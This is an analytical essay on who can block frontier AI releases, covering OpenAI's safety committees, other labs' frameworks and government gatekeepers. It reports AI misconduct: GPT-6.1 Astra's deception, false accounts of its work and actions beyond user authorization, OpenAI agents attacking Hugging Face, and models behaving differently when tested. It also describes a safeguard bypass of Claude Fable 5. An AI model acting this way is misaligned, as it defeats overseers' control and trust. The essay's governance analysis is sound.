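OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, checks whether safeguards are good enough and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. Leadership then makes the final decision and, under OpenAI's framework, can reject the group's advice.

Caputo wanted to protect this group's members from removal. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive could override the group under the first framework, of December 2023. But ETV Bharat reported that the group had to send its reports to the board and leadership at the same time, and that the board could reverse leadership's decision. A board that gets the reports directly doesn't depend on executives to pass on a warning.

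OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. Four months later, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with authority to halt releases.

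In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Four of them concern release decisions:

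- The committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
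- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

These terms are harder to undo than a policy OpenAI could rewrite alone. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a state court settles disputes. The nonprofit must also tell California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to announce individual committee rulings or to report that executives ignored one.

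OpenAI has not updated its framework to reflect the agreement. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, points out that the framework dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a release. Staff who followed the framework would treat leadership's decision as final. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European law. The audit notes that this one doesn't make the advisory group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The group's role therefore rests on the first framework, which is easier to ignore because breaking the second can lead to penalties in California.

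### What the committee knows and has done

The nonprofit's board appoints the committee from among its own directors. According to Not For Private Gain, everyone on that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board in early September 2026. The other committee members were therefore reviewing releases by a company they helped to run. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. Two directors had joined both boards in July, and each runs a business that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

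The committee's members are part-time, and the audit found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping them oversee the company. They could probably get such help, because the California agreement obliges the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and employees, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But someone would have to request it, and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, may not see oversight as the nonprofit's job. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

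The chair's right to information has a similar weakness. He receives what the company's directors receive, so if executives tell the directors little, he learns little too. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over releases, but its real authority depends on what the company chooses to report.

Kolter testified at the same trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its requests for more data had held up a model many other times, and that the company had never pushed back. This testimony is the best evidence that any overseer inside a large AI developer has used its power. It would be stronger if OpenAI had published how long the delays lasted and the reasons for them. The company may not have pushed back because executives respect the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

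The attack on Hugging Face raised a different problem, because the models involved were unreleased. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the cyber tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack began on 11 July. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have intervened. Not For Private Gain found nothing to show whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

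In November 2026 California sued both the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a company spokesperson's response that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified. The state's allegations are unproven, but if the Foundation could be liable for the company's testing, its directors would have a new reason to supervise it closely.

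### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took that post in 2024. The two had to share a decision to go ahead, and the evidence for it, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it, but they did not need either body's approval.

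The trust's power over releases is indirect. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they hold special shares that let them elect some of the company's directors and, over time, a majority. They could therefore choose a board that would replace a reckless chief executive, but this is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

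Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework allows general release of a model that reaches a dangerous capability level only after an internal governance council led by senior executives accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Meta's 2025 framework leaves it to senior leaders. All three frameworks keep the decision with people who answer to the company's management, though a company can still be careful under any of them.

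The table compares these bodies. A dash means that no rule or case is publicly known.

| Body | Who appoints it | Can it block a release? | Who can override it | Is an override made public? | How members leave | What it receives | Known to have blocked anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI advisory group | Chief executive (2023 rule) | No, it advises | Leadership | – | One-year terms (2023 rule) | Test results and safeguard reports | – |
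| OpenAI committee | Nonprofit's board | Yes | Nobody expressly, but the nonprofit's board controls its membership | No rule for single rulings | The nonprofit's board can replace them | Chair gets what company directors get | Two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic scaling officer (2025 policy) | – | Shares the decision with the chief executive | – | – | – | Capability and safeguard reports | – |
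| Anthropic trust | Existing trustees | No, it elects directors | A large majority of shareholders can change its terms | – | One-year terms | Notice of decisions to go ahead | – |
| Google DeepMind councils | – | Yes, for models at a danger threshold | – | – | – | Safety cases | – |
| Meta's senior leaders | Company management | They decide | – | – | – | Risk assessments | Meta delayed a Muse model in 2026; deciding body unknown |
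| Microsoft's responsible executives | Company management | They decide | – | – | – | Test results and a staff recommendation | – |
| Joint Microsoft-OpenAI board | The two companies | Its review was meant to come first | – | – | – | – | – |

Few companies have published anything about overriding or removing the overseer, which matter most if leadership and the overseer disagree. Companies may have private rules, so the empty cells don't show that their overseers are weak. But private rules, like a secret mandate, do little to make a release promise credible.

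### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's models before Microsoft used them in its products. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony that Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it.

The witness, Rosie Campbell, had worked on safety at OpenAI and left at the end of 2024, after the company disbanded two of its safety teams. She didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would follow the process reliably once models became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her speculative opinion, the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, but that comparison doesn't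 bear on whether Microsoft skipped the review.

In this account, the joint board had not yet ruled, so there was no decision to override, and a rule that publicizes or penalizes overrides wouldn't have helped. The model could reach users without the board's approval, so the board depended on staff at two companies to wait for its decision. The board could have had more control if the software that puts a model into service had required a recorded approval. Microsoft would have had to install that check on its own systems too, because OpenAI's controls would not stop Microsoft from switching on a model it already had.

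The test also reached users in only one country, and engineers may see such a trial as an experiment before release. A gate has to specify how many outside users a test can have before it needs approval. Otherwise a company can keep expanding small trials until the formal release changes very little.

A joint board lets each partner object to the other's haste, but Microsoft and OpenAI both wanted to launch GPT-4. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and wanted the model in its products, and OpenAI gained from Microsoft's success. Neither had much reason to insist on a review that would slow the launch, so their joint board may have been no more independent than a committee inside one company.

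### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. In a short public statement, the board accused him of not being consistently candid with it. He returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Of the four directors who removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever lost or gave up their seats.

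The directors objected to how little they were told. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help it oversee him. She attributed his dismissal to a pattern of behaviour rather than any one act. McCauley testified that the directors weren't confident they were properly informed (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

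These overseers lost their positions after using their power, but they had not blocked a release. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, and OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The new directors had an interest in that finding. The finding also only partly conflicts with Toner's testimony, because a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it can't judge whether a product is safe.

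The board's decision to fire Altman took effect immediately, but the directors lacked support from the people who could make it impossible to sustain. Employees had a financial stake in the company, and Microsoft could hire all of them. The directors published almost no evidence, so potential supporters had little basis for taking their side. In Lohmann's theory, an audience protects an institution by penalizing those who overrule it, but in this case the audience objected to the board itself, and the directors bore the consequences.

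The 2025 conditions would remove only part of this danger, because they protect the committee's powers much better than they protect its members. OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that the nonprofit's board can use special shares to replace the company's directors at any time, and nothing in the conditions stops that board from replacing the committee's members. The California agreement requires notice before a material change to the committee's authority, but not before a change of members. Delaware gets notice of significant changes in governance, which might include the removal of the chair. If most of the staff again threatened to leave over a blocked launch, the directors would again have to choose between their ruling and the company's survival.

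### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI cited safety as the reason, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. The model had improved in that it gave up less often when a task became hard. OpenAI apparently had to weigh that persistence against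 the risk that the model would carry on without permission.

It is less clear who made the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained it to the press, but the news reports don't identify the decision-maker. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published seven weeks later, states that the Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the group reviewed this one. Executives could have shelved the model on staff advice, with the committee only hearing about it afterwards. In that case, the developer used its own discretion carefully, and the episode is little evidence about delegation. If the committee instead forced the decision on them, it would be the clearest known example of an overseer stopping a major release.

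The rule behind the decision is also uncertain. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were deception and disobedience. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models that reach users (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*), but didn't give a score that the model had failed to reach. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the announcement, that it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks every major training run should have.

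The missing threshold makes the next decision hard to predict. If GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority in, say, 4 per cent of tests and a successor does so in 3 per cent, outsiders can't tell whether the successor should pass. OpenAI could release it and truthfully claim an improvement. However, deciding without a fixed threshold lets the company respond to a fault that nobody expected when the rules were written.

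Holding back this model was probably a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it seemed. The company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and told reporters that more models would follow soon. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, and customers who lost data or money would complain to OpenAI. A company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. Public scrutiny was intense because of the summer's incidents and a breach on 20 September, although the breach involved a different model. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch under these conditions, which were unusually favourable to caution.

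### Strict overseers and separate ones

An overseer that doesn't share a company's interest in a launch is separate from the company, but it isn't necessarily strict. OpenAI's conditions mostly create separation. Directors barred from considering profits on safety questions have one less reason to hurry, but nothing requires them to worry more about harm than Altman does. The mission doesn't guarantee strictness either, because a director who believes, as Bostrom's argument suggests, that powerful AI could save millions of lives might vote for a faster release in good faith.

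The committee can halt a model even if it meets the published thresholds, so it could be stricter than OpenAI's rules. Whether it is stricter depends on its members. OpenAI has not published a test of their attitude to risk, and the directors who choose them also run the company.

Separation may be enough if it is real. In the worked model of early release, an overseer no stricter than the developer but with no wish for the extra sales gave a loss of 1.5, against 1.73 for the best strict overseer who wants them. An overseer who is no stricter and wants half as large an advantage as the developer does, which may be a fair description of someone who sits on both boards, gives

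$$k^2 + \frac{(k/2)^2}{w} + \frac{s^2w}{1+w} = 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75$$

when $w$, $k$ and $s^2$ are all 1. On these invented numbers, removing half of the temptation helps about as much as the best possible dose of strictness. These are losses for the developer, though, and the public may still want somebody stricter.

Anthropic's trustees are also separate, since they own no part of the company, but they don't decide on releases. Its scaling officer does, and the current one, Kaplan, is a founder with a large interest in the company's success. He may well be more cautious than his colleagues, but the next appointee might not be. As far as their frameworks show, the councils and executives at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are not designed to be strict or separate.

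Good evidence of strictness would be a list of models that the overseer stopped even though executives wanted to release them and they met every published threshold. OpenAI's committee has requested two delays, which may include such cases. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, but its agreement with California doesn't require the report to include the committee's decisions.

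## Governments and outside evaluators as release gatekeepers

A company can't replace a government the way it can replace its own overseer. Officials and outside evaluators also don't usually own shares in the developer or earn a bonus when a model ships. But their powers differ widely. Some governments can block a release or order a model off the market, while auditors can only inspect a company and report what they find. Government testing institutes and most private evaluators see a model before release only if the developer invites them.

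### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it to defend software. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

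Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave Anthropic no details of the evidence. A senior official instead blamed the company's response to the vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

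Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power that an expert told Reuters the department had never used. Export rules also let the department require a licence for items that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), doubts that these powers extend that far. The department had long advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

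The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. There were over 100 of them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company had also found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the one exploit. The Commerce Department's testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

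These findings support different conclusions. If weaker models could do the same work, the bypass added almost no danger and the new classifier was hardly necessary. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. According to GovConWire, Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had done to get the first clearance. Outsiders therefore can't tell which evidence persuaded the government, or what the next developer would have to show.

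That month the government was stricter than Anthropic, but it may not have been consistent. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved it. If so, they changed their minds within three days of the release.

Suspending a model after launch does a different kind of damage from delaying it, because customers have by then rebuilt their software around it. If a government suspends one launch in five for 19 days, the average interruption is under four days per launch, far less than a month's review of every model. But customers who expect suspensions will keep a second supplier however careful the developer is, so the developer gains less by being trustworthy.

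### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, so politics had weakened the review before it began.

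The order states that its review section doesn't authorize compulsory licensing, but officials can still use other laws, as they did with Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and didn't want this to become the long-term default.

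Leicht's *Locked Down* concludes that no sane developer will again release a frontier model without asking first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice, although the two think tanks have very different politics. An essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a basis in statute. That may be true of a formal scheme, but when a developer complies with an informal request, there is no order for a court to review.

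The administration finished the rules for the review in August and kept them private, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models they covered. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train models to do well or badly on them. It could still publish the thresholds, deadlines and names of the officials who decide.

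The review is also narrow. The classified test measures hacking ability, so it might have missed the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A government can be much stricter than a developer about one danger and ignore another.

### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission doesn't approve models beforehand, so a developer can release a model and dispute any objections afterward.

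Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, which may not deter a company from bringing forward an important launch by two months. Losing the European market would hurt the company far more. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have ordered any developer to withdraw a model, so nobody knows how much evidence it would want before doing so. Italy's data protection authority acted faster under privacy law in 2023, when its order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

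The European Commission is probably stricter than the developers, because it answers for harm to Europeans while most of the profits go to American companies. Because those companies are American, the Commission is also exposed to pressure from the US government, which could respond to a recall with tariffs.

### State laws and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives no official the power to stop a release. The version the legislature passed in 2025 included a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it. The final text requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

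Each developer writes its own framework, so the Act is roughly as strict as the developer was when it wrote the framework. This still helps with time inconsistency, because breaking the framework becomes illegal as well as embarrassing. But the fines are very small compared with the revenue from a major launch, and a developer may be able to rewrite its framework before the framework becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

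Illinois SB 315 relies on annual audits. If a developer releases models evenly through the year, the average model has been in use for six months when the next audit starts, and its successor may already be on sale. An annual audit is therefore a poor gate for any single release, but it could reveal that a company routinely skips its own procedures, a problem that would affect later models too.

Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers' models, which would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill would let an auditor block a release. A developer free to choose its certifier would be tempted to pick a lenient one, so the state would have to check the certifiers' work. Lawsuits such as California's against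 OpenAI are a stronger route, because a court can order a company to change its practices.

Federal law may become stricter following the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the Act and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Neither proposal was law at the start of December.

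The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It remains nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The federal task force responsible for the accord adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December.

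According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date, so the wording is weakest for the body most able to act on bad news. Each company hires its own auditor, and none of these commitments gives the auditor any power over a release.

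### Testing by invitation

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed evaluators in their companies, which would give them more access than evaluators who receive a finished model shortly before launch. Embedded evaluators could see failed tests, internal warnings and changes of plan that a developer might leave out of a report. However, neither company appears to have given them the right to delay a release.

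The clearest example of such access so far came before the pledges, when the research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Leicht observes that many people in AI safety would have felt much worse if an ill-equipped intelligence agency had investigated instead. But the investigators arrived after the harm, and a developer is more willing to admit outsiders when the failure is already public.

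Embedded evaluators could slow a release even without a veto. If they had the right to publish a list of unfinished tests on launch day, going ahead would hurt leadership's reputation. The developer must not be able to edit the list or end the contract before publication. Evaluators who depend on one company for most of their income may still hesitate to embarrass it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI also test models before release by agreement with developers. Both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Anthropic says this testing took thousands of hours across all the testers. Neither institute can stop a release itself. CAISI's opinion mattered more in late June because its parent department had already imposed controls and could decide whether to lift them.

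After the suspension, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials would also get access to the safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers would work alongside them during tests. This should give the government better evidence before launch, when delaying a model does less damage than recalling it later. Anthropic can still withdraw the offer, although its experience in June gives it a strong reason not to.

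The table compares the gatekeepers. The judgements about strictness are rough, because several of them have not yet had to make a difficult decision.

| Gatekeeper | Power over a release | Stricter than the developer? | How politics could make it more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Can require a licence, which took Fable 5 offline | Yes in June 2026, on hacking | The secretary can reverse an order within days |
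| Federal review led by the NSA | Up to 30 days of early access, voluntary on paper | Unknown, because the threshold is classified | The president can amend or revoke the order |
| European Commission | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Probably, but untested | Trade threats from Washington |
| New York | Fines, but no power to stop a release | No, it enforces the developer's own framework | The legislature can weaken the law again |
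| Auditors under the White House accord | None | Depends on whom the company hires | The accord has no legal force |
| AISI and CAISI | None | Possibly, but they only advise | Governments control their budgets and leadership |
| Embedded evaluators | None known | Possibly, if they don't depend on the developer for income | Little direct influence, but the developer can end their access |

### Capture, delay, expertise and political pressure

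A gatekeeper can end up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The Commerce Department's handling of AI chips illustrates the risk. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though none of the chips had shipped. A month later the department suspended Fable 5, partly because it feared Chinese military intelligence.

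Secret rules make regulatory capture easier. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest developers had read the unpublished federal framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out. A small company can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, so a larger rival may pass the release gate sooner with an equally dangerous model. Publishing the rules would fix much of this. Leicht would also divide authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators, so that a company would have to win over several bodies.

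A government can also use a veto for purposes unrelated to safety. An article from the James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions, which could come to include limits on speech. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The suspension was not necessarily retaliation, because the Amazon report was real and OpenAI had to restrict a launch in the same month. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown could have obstructed the sale. This gave the company good reason to accept terms it thought unjustified.

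*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) proposes judging this kind of power by whether the people affected can challenge a decision and get it reviewed. The Fable order did poorly on this test, since Anthropic received little explanation and had to comply at once. A law could require written reasons, a fast appeal, and an automatic end to any suspension after 14 days unless the government showed its evidence to a judge. Under such a law, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence for the Fable order by 26 June or let the order lapse.

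Developers also complain that outside review is slow. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes Anthropic's objection that treating every narrow bypass like Fable's "would essentially halt all new model deployments". RANE adds that American restrictions could help Chinese competitors. A 30-day review delays release less if it runs alongside the developer's own final tests, and it doesn't change the competition among American companies if all of them face it. But it doesn't slow foreign developers, so the objection to delay is strongest when a foreign rival is close behind.

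Clearer standards would prevent some delays. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. The criteria are how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, but the companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone, because they would be judging their own failures.

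Lack of expertise is harder to fix. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this. Officials without the necessary skills may approve a dangerous model or, as may have happened with Fable 5, overreact to a minor flaw. Leicht expects outside evaluators to build expertise faster than governments, which would let agencies hire them to do the testing and still make the release decision themselves.

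The Fable case supports using many testers. Amazon's researchers reported a bypass that testers had apparently missed, or had not treated as serious, during thousands of hours of organized testing. But Amazon develops its own AI models and also invests in Anthropic, and companies will sometimes gain from reporting a competitor's flaws. A gatekeeper that acts on such reports needs enough expertise to check them before it withdraws a model from public use.
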